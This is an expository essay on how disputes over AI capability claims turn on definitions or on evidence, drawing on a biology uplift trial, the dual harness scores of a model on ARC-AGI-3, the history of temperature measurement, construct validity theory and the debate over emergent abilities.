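# Definitional and evidential bottlenecks in claims about AI capability

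## Two ways a capability claim can get stuck

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something or has some cognitive property, for example that it can find security holes in software, that it reasons, or that it is general. Researchers usually test such claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but disputes can continue for years after the tests. A dispute has an evidential bottleneck when nobody has run the decisive experiment, or when the results were too imprecise to use. It has a definitional bottleneck when both sides accept the results but still disagree because they apply a word such as "reasons" or "general" by different rules. Both names are descriptive labels, not established terms.

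Claims based on published benchmarks can get stuck in both ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

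### From a term to a verdict

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that "model M is able to do X" means, roughly, that M would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Before anyone can check such a claim, someone has to decide which situations give the model a chance to show the ability and what counts as success in each. One of their examples, adding two positive two-digit integers, is simple enough to work through in full.

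The term is the phrase in dispute, here "can add". The construct is the property that people want the term to name, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from the model's answers. An operational definition ties the construct to a procedure and an outcome. Under one such definition, a model can add if it gets at least 99% of answers right when asked to add pairs of numbers from 10 to 99 without a calculator. The test applies that procedure to a particular model, and the result is its score, say 7,950 right answers out of 8,100. The verdict is the conclusion the operational definition gives for that result. Here the verdict is no, because 7,950 out of 8,100 is 98.1%.

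Social scientists have long used a similar chain, because they also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply one version of it to AI evaluation. It runs from a "background concept", the full range of meanings a word carries, to an explicit definition, then to instruments such as scoring rules, and finally to the measurements. They use it to separate debates about whether a definition captures what people want from debates about whether an instrument measures what the definition describes. For disputes about capability, it helps to add the verdict as a further step, since people usually accept a figure like 98.1% but often disagree about whether it means that a system "can" do the task.

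A capability claim faces an evidential bottleneck when the test is defined but there is too little evidence to tell whether the model passes. Suppose the tester has tried only 20 sums and the model got all of them right. A model with a true success rate of 95% would do this about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), so the tester cannot tell from 20 sums whether the model clears a 99% bar. The tester can resolve this by trying more sums, up to all 8,100 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 10 to 99.

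A definitional bottleneck occurs further up, between the construct and the operational definition. If one person requires 99% accuracy and another requires 95%, they can run all 8,100 sums, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether the model can add. The same can happen if only one of them allows the model to use a calculator.

### Suppose all the results were in

A basic test for telling the two apart is to ask whether both parties would still disagree about the claim if they knew and accepted every relevant result. If they would, the bottleneck is definitional; otherwise, it is evidential.

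Let $R$ be a complete set of results, and let $D_A(R)$ and $D_B(R)$ be the verdicts that the rules of parties A and B give for it. In a purely evidential dispute, $D_A$ and $D_B$ match on every $R$ that is still possible, but the shared verdict is yes for some of them and no for others, so the parties are guessing at $R$. In a purely definitional dispute, the parties know $R$ and $D_A(R) \neq D_B(R)$. In a mixed dispute, $R$ is still unknown, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ differ on some of its possible values. The parties have to separate the two parts of a mixed dispute before they can work on it, because more data helps only with the evidential part.

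"Relevant" has a broad meaning here. If A thinks that scores obtained with a calculator are irrelevant and B thinks that they are exactly what matters, the imagined results have to include scores with and without a calculator. Otherwise the test can't detect their disagreement.

A definitional bottleneck resembles what philosophers call a verbal dispute. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with William James's story of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but never gets from its front to its back. They agree about who moved where and disagree only about what "go round" means. Chalmers also describes partly verbal disputes, which are close to the mixed case because the parties disagree about both a word and the facts.

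Two of Chalmers's observations apply to capability claims. First, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it and what they already agree about, not on the sentence alone. Two researchers who have read the same logs may disagree about "This model can reason" because they define reasoning differently, while two others who share a definition may disagree because they haven't read the logs. Second, a dispute about words can still be worth having. Chalmers's examples are laws and contracts, where someone has to settle what a word covers before anyone knows whether a party is in breach.

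Definitional bottlenecks in AI research often go unstated. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes one in arguments about scaling, the steady improvement of models as developers make them larger. Researchers who think of intelligence as a single universal capacity read the improvement as progress towards general intelligence, while those who think of it as many capacities, each bound to its setting, read the same curves as gains on particular tasks. Another data point would not resolve this disagreement. Few of these researchers state which conception they hold, and Oldenburg and her co-authors infer it from the methods they choose.

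### Too few novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, run in the laboratory, of whether access to LLMs helps beginners carry out difficult laboratory biology. Benchmarks of written virology questions provide only indirect evidence on this question. The answer matters for security because the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus.

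Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of the time. Its preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Each task had a numerical pass mark, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The trial therefore had a construct, an operational definition that both sceptics and people worried about the risk could accept, and a careful test.

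Few people in the study succeeded. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), but nine completions are too few to provide much evidence in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLM access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate leans towards a modest benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit. The pooled analysis was also post hoc, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

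Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they got, they put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. How large would a trial have to be to do better? The usual approximation for comparing two proportions, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

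people per group. Take $p_1 = 0.066$, the rate in the internet group. Doubling the odds gives $p_2 \approx 0.123$, and $n$ comes out near 440, or almost six times the size of the real trial. That is expensive, but it is an ordinary kind of expense.

The trial also gives weak guidance about later models, because participants spent most of their time with systems released by June 2025. A new trial could keep the tasks, pass marks and blinding, and change only the models and the number of participants. Its result would answer the question as posed, because people who accept this endpoint already agree on what would prove them wrong, even if they disagree about the effect.

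The dispute becomes mixed, though, if the claim changes from "raises the completion rate" to "gives meaningful uplift". Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful. Suppose one official sets the bar at a 1.2-fold increase and another at a 2-fold increase. If the true figure is 0.9 or 2.5, they will agree once they know it. If it is 1.4, they will still disagree, however many novices are recruited. All three values lie inside the pooled interval. The officials could also disagree about which outcome to measure. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 monitored procedural steps, so an official who counts progress sees a benefit, while one who counts finished workflows sees none.

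### One model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for it on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, on the same day. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the square of the ratio of human baseline actions to the AI's actions, so a level that takes a person 10 actions and the AI 100 earns 1%. Reasoning steps inside the model do not count as actions.

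The two sets of scores come from different harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes both. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replace the older parts of long conversations with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings on the 55 "semi-private" games that it keeps off the public internet.

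| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

There is disagreement about whether Astra plays unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, but the best score with the Standard harness is 62.7%. Even if a thousand runs with each harness removed all doubt about these figures, the disagreement would remain, because it is about whether "Astra" means the model behind a common interface or the model together with the memory its developer built for it.

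Both sides have serious reasons. ARC Prize holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies. A harness may also add human ingenuity that is then credited to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model scored 0.0% unaided on one variant of a game and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had engineered on a few public games. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

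Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the opposite case. The official harness then discarded an OpenAI model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning retained, and sells them that way. When it switched on retention and compaction, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

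The objection about smuggled cleverness is weaker against settings like these, which nobody built for these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this point. He still rules out custom harnesses, but considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and testers clearly report settings and costs.

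No fact about the network decides where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin call the choice "largely conventional" and suggest a rule of thumb: treat a piece of surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. By this rule, retained reasoning belongs to the model in tests that always run OpenAI's models as OpenAI deploys them, but to the test conditions in tests that compare several companies, where it varies. ARC Prize now publishes both figures under separate labels because, it says, the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". That is the right fix and needed no further runs, but it came too late for some readers. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,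 not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

More testing would help answer the remaining evidential questions about the case. ARC Prize uses a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort on the Standard harness, which may reflect that variation or a real difference. The published scores do not separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction. They also do not show whether other companies' models would gain as much from their own adapters, or which of the two figures better predicts performance outside puzzle games. Treating the 55 games as a sample from a larger pool adds a standard error of at most about seven points to the 62.7%, however unevenly Astra scored across them. That error matters for close comparisons between models, but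 it is far too small to explain the gap between the harnesses.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Someone who mistakes a definitional bottleneck for an evidential one orders experiments that cannot settle the dispute. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 in total. Repeating them all would make the figures in both columns more precise but would not resolve the argument about Astra. Adding a sentence that names the harness would resolve most of it at no cost.

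The opposite mistake is to treat missing evidence as a dispute about definitions. If biosecurity officials treated the novice trial as a disagreement over the meaning of "uplift", they could spend a year refining the word and still not know whether LLM access more than doubles completion of the core tasks or cuts it to a quarter. The discussion would cost less than laboratory work, but officials would still be setting policy with that uncertainty, which a few hundred more participants could reduce.

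## How a term is tied to a measurement

Officials cannot determine from trial results what counts as "meaningful uplift", so someone has to choose a rule for interpreting them. Some rules are still better than others. Physicists had the same problem with length, pressure and temperature, and psychologists had it with intelligence. Both found ways to use evidence against bad definitions, although evidence alone was never enough to identify a single good one.

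### One procedure, one concept

The simplest way to tie a term to a measurement is to define it as nothing more than the measurement procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and his position became known as operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, traces it partly to Bridgman's laboratory at Harvard. Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent a series of new gauges, and it was not obvious that they all measured "pressure" in the old sense.

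Bridgman's main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and for the stars they rely on much longer chains of inference. He held that different procedures define different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. Applying this rule to AI would end many definitional disputes at once. ARC Prize did something similar when it published GPT-6 Astra's scores under two harness labels.

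Under Bridgman's rule, though, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer would measure two different properties because they work by different procedures, and nobody could say that one of them gives the wrong temperature. Yet *Philosophical problems concerning the meaning of measurement in physics* (1958) points out that scientists continually ask which of two conflicting measurements is correct. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that the rule would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end, whereas science aims to connect phenomena with a simple, unified account. Donald Gillies, another philosopher of science, argued that if a procedure defines a concept, it cannot fail to measure it. Any set of questions labelled "reasoning" would then measure reasoning, even if a model had memorised the answers.

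Bridgman was less strict in practice. He allowed one name for several procedures if they gave the same numbers wherever their ranges overlapped, and he later admitted that equating meaning with operations went too far. Psychologists kept a milder version of his idea. The philosopher Uljana Feest describes them as "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept. A 99% pass mark defines "can add" in this sense. Testers use the phrase that way for now and can still ask whether the pass mark was a good choice.

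### What makes one definition better than another

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his four criteria for judging the replacement. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place for that purpose. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, which means that people can use it to state many general laws. If several candidates meet these three criteria equally well, the simplest is best.

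A standard illustration is the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales because they live in the sea and swim. Zoologists excluded whales, which made their concept less similar to the everyday one but much more fruitful, since they could now make general claims about how fish breathe and reproduce. The everyday concept was too vague to single out one exact replacement, so a replacement could be better or worse, but it would be odd to call the zoologists' definition true and the older one false.

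Fruitfulness is the criterion that depends on evidence. Suppose that models scoring above 99% on two-digit sums almost always process invoices correctly, while models scoring between 95% and 99% often fail. The stricter definition of "can add" would then support a useful generalisation that the looser one does not, and only testing could show this. But the four criteria can conflict, and the method does not specify how much weight each should get. Two people could agree on every test result and still prefer different definitions, because one cares mostly about ordinary usage and the other mostly about prediction.

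### Choosing a thermometer

The history of temperature shows how people can improve a definition without first knowing the right one. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, goes through it step by step. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker marked degrees by his own standard, without any agreement with the others. One remedy was to use fixed points, such as the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water. Makers still had to divide up the range in between, and different fluids divided it differently:

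| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three fluids agree at 0 and 100 only because the makers put those marks there. Chang calls the difficulty between those marks the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike). Nobody can observe temperature directly as a number, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the volume of a fluid. The inference needs a law, $X = f(Y)$, that gives the temperature $X$ for each volume $Y$. Testing a proposed law would require comparing its output with known temperatures, which nobody can have without a thermometer that already works. More readings do not help, because every reading depends on the law in question.

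Jean-André De Luc tried to break this circle in 1772 by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture exactly halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the halfway point was 40. Mercury came closest with a reading of 38.6, against 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water. But De Luc had assumed that a given amount of heat warms water by the same amount at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's that they were cooler. Settling the question would have required measuring how much heat water absorbs at each temperature, which again requires a trustworthy thermometer.

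The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, made progress by asking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property known as comparability. This was easier to answer than which fluid showed the true temperature. Mercury thermometers agreed poorly; when an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better, staying within about 0.3°C of each other up to roughly 340°C.

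Regnault's test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which says that if temperature is a real property, one bath cannot have two temperatures at the same moment. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes comparability as a minimum condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Mercury's failure was therefore a problem for anyone who wanted to define temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, because that definition gave two values for one hot bath. A follower of Bridgman could rescue the definition by specifying the type of glass, but would then need a separate concept of temperature for each type.

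Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer, but it may not leave only one to choose. If air thermometers had agreed with one another, and alcohol thermometers had too, but the two types had disagreed, the test would have given no reason to choose between them. Regnault also could not justify air by appealing to how gases behave in general, because a thermometer filled with sulfuric-acid gas read almost 3°C lower than the air thermometer at about 320°C. He did not show that air expands evenly with temperature. Mapping Ignorance notes that at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

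Regnault even used mercury thermometers, the old standard, inside the air thermometers that replaced them as the standard. They measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, which held so little air that a small error there hardly mattered, and mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100°C. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then derived a definition of temperature from thermodynamics, independent of any particular fluid. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this definition in practice. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to get better data, and use those data to correct or replace the standard.

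In the 18th century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns in which mercury vaporised and glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, and based a new scale on the amount of shrinkage. By Bridgman's rule, this was a new concept. But people wanted to know what it meant in ordinary degrees, and Wedgwood's conversion gave the unlikely figure of 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell attacked some of his other results. Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

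Daniell's objection relied on familiar connections between temperature, fuel and melting, which everyone expected to hold in a kiln as well as in a kitchen, so it did not need a thermometer. People who apply a word like "reasoning" to language models are also extending it to a new range and can use similar connections. If a model got top marks on a reasoning benchmark but failed at everything that people normally do by reasoning, critics could reject the benchmark without having a better one.

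### When definitions and facts change together

When physicists switched from mercury to air thermometers, they learned something about mercury and glass, and they also changed what they meant by an exact temperature. The two changes are hard to separate, which is the most serious objection to sorting disputes into evidential and definitional ones. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis on its own. A failed prediction shows that at least one of a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

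The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to meaning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, summarises Quine's web of belief, in which each term gets its meaning from its connections to other terms and to observation. A surprising result can lead people to revise any part of the web, including the parts they used to treat as definitions. On this view, there is no sharp line between changing a definition and changing a belief. Carnap tried to draw such a line, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* dates his definitive account of it to 1958.

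Quine's point is a problem for the basic test for a definitional bottleneck, which is whether two parties would still disagree if they knew every result. In the test, each party's rule stays fixed while the imagined results vary, but people change their rules when results surprise them. Someone who insists on 99% accuracy for addition might settle for 95% after learning that careful adults only manage 96%. Their present rule would then be a poor guide to what they would say if they knew every result.

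One reply is that the line between definitional and evidential disputes only has to hold for stated parties, with stated rules, at a stated time. Suppose, using Regnault's figures, that in 1847 one physicist defines temperature by air and another by mercury in ordinary glass, and they disagree about whether a bath is hotter than 352°C. The air thermometer reads 350°C and the mercury thermometer reads 354°C. Both physicists accept both readings and still disagree, so their dispute is definitional. If the second physicist switches to air a year later, the dispute ends, but it was still definitional in 1847. This reply does not require any definition of temperature to be permanent or immune to evidence.

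Recording when each rule was adopted also helps others judge a change of mind. If the second physicist changes his rule because mercury thermometers disagree with each other, he has a good reason that would apply to any bath. If he changes it only because he dislikes the verdict on this one, others can see that he is avoiding the result. Without a record of the earlier rule, they could not distinguish the two cases.

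The dispute between De Luc and Dalton is a problem for this reply. They could have agreed on every thermometer reading and still disagreed about the real temperature of a mixture, because they disagreed about how much heat water absorbs at different temperatures, which both considered a question of fact. If the imagined results include the true heat capacity of water at every temperature, they would settle the matter, and the dispute was evidential. If they include only what someone could observe without already trusting a thermometer, they would not settle it, and the dispute looks definitional. So the parties also have to state which observations they would both accept as results. With that addition the reply works, but only for sorting particular disputes, which people may have to sort again later, and not for dividing sentences into definitions and facts once and for all.

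Experimenters can also limit the problem Duhem described by assuming less. De Luc's test depended on two substantial assumptions about heat, so a bad result could be the fault of either. Regnault's test assumed little beyond the principle of single value, so when his mercury thermometers disagreed, little except the thermometers could be at fault. Chang uses the term "minimalist overdetermination" for this strategy of determining the same quantity in several ways, with as few assumptions as possible, and checking whether the results match.

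### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists had to act before this debate ended, because schools and employers were already using their tests. They say a good test needs construct validity, the degree to which its scores support the way people interpret them. Freiesleben compares three influential accounts of construct validity.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the earliest of these accounts in 1955. They defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of lawlike relations that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. On their account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to other scores in the way the network predicts. For example, the network might predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory and are independent of emotional intelligence.

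Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions that people draw from it. A score is valid for a particular interpretation or use if there is a good argument from one to the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such an argument as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of further assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. Suppose a model gets 98% of a sample of two-digit sums right. To conclude that it would do about as well on other two-digit sums, a tester has to assume that the sample is large and representative and that the model did not see it in training. To conclude that it can keep a shop's accounts, the tester also has to assume that it would pick out the right numbers to add. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure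 is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each of them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued for a stricter standard, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its fluid expand. A reasoning benchmark would meet it only if models had an attribute of reasoning that produced their answers.

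The word "valid" can therefore create its own definitional bottleneck. A reasoning benchmark's scores might correlate with other abilities as theory predicts, and reliably predict which models do well at legal research, even though nobody has found anything inside the models that corresponds to reasoning. The benchmark would count as valid under Cronbach and Meehl's account, and under Kane's for choosing a legal research tool, but not yet under Borsboom's. Freiesleben and Zezulka see no need to choose just one account, because they think a causal account defines validity and Kane's describes how to argue for it.

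### Freiesleben's case for networks

For LLMs, Freiesleben picks Cronbach and Meehl's account. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as particular places or simple addition. This objection to the causal account depends on what researchers have found so far, and it would lose much of its force if they discovered a mechanism behind a broad range of reasoning tasks.

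He complains that Messick and Kane say little about what a test measures. Their approach works well when everyone knows what "addition" is and the open question is what follows from a score. It helps much less when people disagree about what "reasoning" is, and Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network. Networks are also easier to build for models than for people, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to give hundreds of tests to the same volunteers.

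Borsboom objects to networks on the grounds that correlations are never enough and rarely identify a psychological term unambiguously, since two different attributes might have the same pattern of correlations. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure behind the scores would leave systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for measuring the attribute. This reply is fair but limited, because a network can show that a benchmark does not measure reasoning but cannot prove that one does.

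Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write any test questions. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor that explains why the capabilities correlate. The researchers then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, one of which could be continuing sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13.

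The questions in a task benchmark must represent the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Two benchmarks that different teams built for the same task should rank models in much the same order, which is close to Regnault's comparability test. Anyone who wants to use the scores to predict something else, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, has to show that the scores do predict it.

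After that, the researchers combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning and compare it with their scores for other capabilities. If the network links reasoning to working memory, but models with high reasoning scores have poor working memory scores, the fault could lie in the benchmarks or in the network. Freiesleben recognises that this is Duhem's problem again. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That seems sensible for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks would make the human theory impossible to refute.

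The alternative is to revise the network, and Freiesleben accepts that this changes the meaning of "reasoning". Two teams with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning, even if they use the same word and the same questions. Writing the networks down makes this disagreement easier to find, though it does not remove it, because each team has to say which abilities should go together. Others can then see where the teams' predictions differ and test them there.

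### Does one ability lie behind the scores?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applies this kind of thinking to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions about logic, language and common sense. Kearns argues that there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz. In his data, every pair of tasks correlates positively. The correlations average 0.64 and range from 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects.

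Earlier studies explained such patterns with a latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

$$B = LF + E$$

Here $B$ is the table of benchmark scores. $F$ holds each model's level on a few hidden factors, which are meant to be its capabilities. $L$ records how strongly each task depends on each factor, and $E$ is the error specific to each task. Using this method on 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a single factor behind all their benchmarks, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores. They named this factor "Artificial General Ability".

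Kearns suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for size. Humans have nothing comparable to a parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a neural network, but larger models tend to do better at almost everything. His "structured capabilities model" therefore treats each capability as partly a product of size:

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $f_j$ is the list of capabilities of model $j$, $n_j$ is its parameter count, $w$ says how much each capability grows with size, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever size does not explain.

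He made a second change as well. Scores flatten out near the level of random guessing and near 100%, so the same gain in ability can produce a large or a small gain in the score. Kearns corrected for this with a transformation based on

$$\log\frac{b-c}{1-b}$$

where $b$ is the score and $c$ is the score from guessing. On a task with two options, $c$ is 0.5, so a score of 75% becomes 0, and scores closer to 50% or 100% are spread further apart.

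With the transformed scores, Kearns compared a model that ignores size with one that includes it:

| Measure of fit | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | higher | 0.9836 | 0.9782 |
| RMSEA | lower | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |
| SRMR | lower | 0.0110 | 0.0135 |
| AIC | lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The model without size does slightly better on the first three measures, which show how closely a model reproduces the patterns in the data. The model with size does better on the last two, which measure how probable a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Kearns puts more weight on these two. They are good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but they don't show whether the general factor is real.

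Kearns's evidence on the general factor is less convincing. He concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, but transforming the scores broke up that factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. In the standard model, with untransformed scores and no information about size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. With transformed scores and still no information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. In the structured capabilities model, which uses the transformed scores and adds size, they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

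Other results from the thesis support the same conclusion. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks still had a good deal in common. The factors in his model can also correlate with each other, so a general ability could still underlie all of them.

Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task that the model had not been fitted to. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, fitted the predictions on the lowest 80% of scores and tested them on the rest. His average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that summarises the scores without allowing for error in individual tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. His method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, a result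 that chance alone would match or beat about 18% of the time.

The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its tests had become outdated, so the factors may look different in newer models. Kearns also acknowledges that he derived the factors from the data instead of specifying them beforehand. Freiesleben's procedure would require researchers to predict the pattern first. Ilić and Gignac had tried something close to that with the CHC theory, but could not get an acceptable fit when they divided the benchmarks into the theory's capabilities.

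Kearns concludes that researchers should build a list of capabilities from the models' own results rather than import whole theories of human ability. Freiesleben wants to begin with the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the researchers intend. In Carnap's terms, Freiesleben gives more weight to similarity and Kearns to fruitfulness. Better data could show that the human theory fits models badly, but could not settle how important it is for a technical term to keep its everyday meaning.

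The three main factors that Kearns found show the same difficulty on a small scale. One is strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. Another combines formal logic with detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and involves keeping track of changes over many steps. Someone who thinks of reasoning as deduction would call the second factor reasoning, and would have to accept that it includes detecting sarcasm. Someone who thinks of it as working through a long problem would choose the third. Scores from another thousand models might change the factors, but people would still have to decide which, if any, to call reasoning.

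## When an ability counts as emergent

The last of Kearns's three factors appears mostly in the largest models. Researchers call such abilities "emergent", and since 2022 they have argued about whether language models have any. Part of the argument was about how the tests were scored, and researchers have made good progress on that part through experiments. Those experiments cannot settle the rest, which is about what criteria an ability must meet to count as emergent.

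### Absent, then present

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Most of the later debate goes back to their definition. Their idea of emergence comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", about large systems that behave in ways their parts do not.

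"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes short sums among its examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on them as training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and 540 billion parameters.

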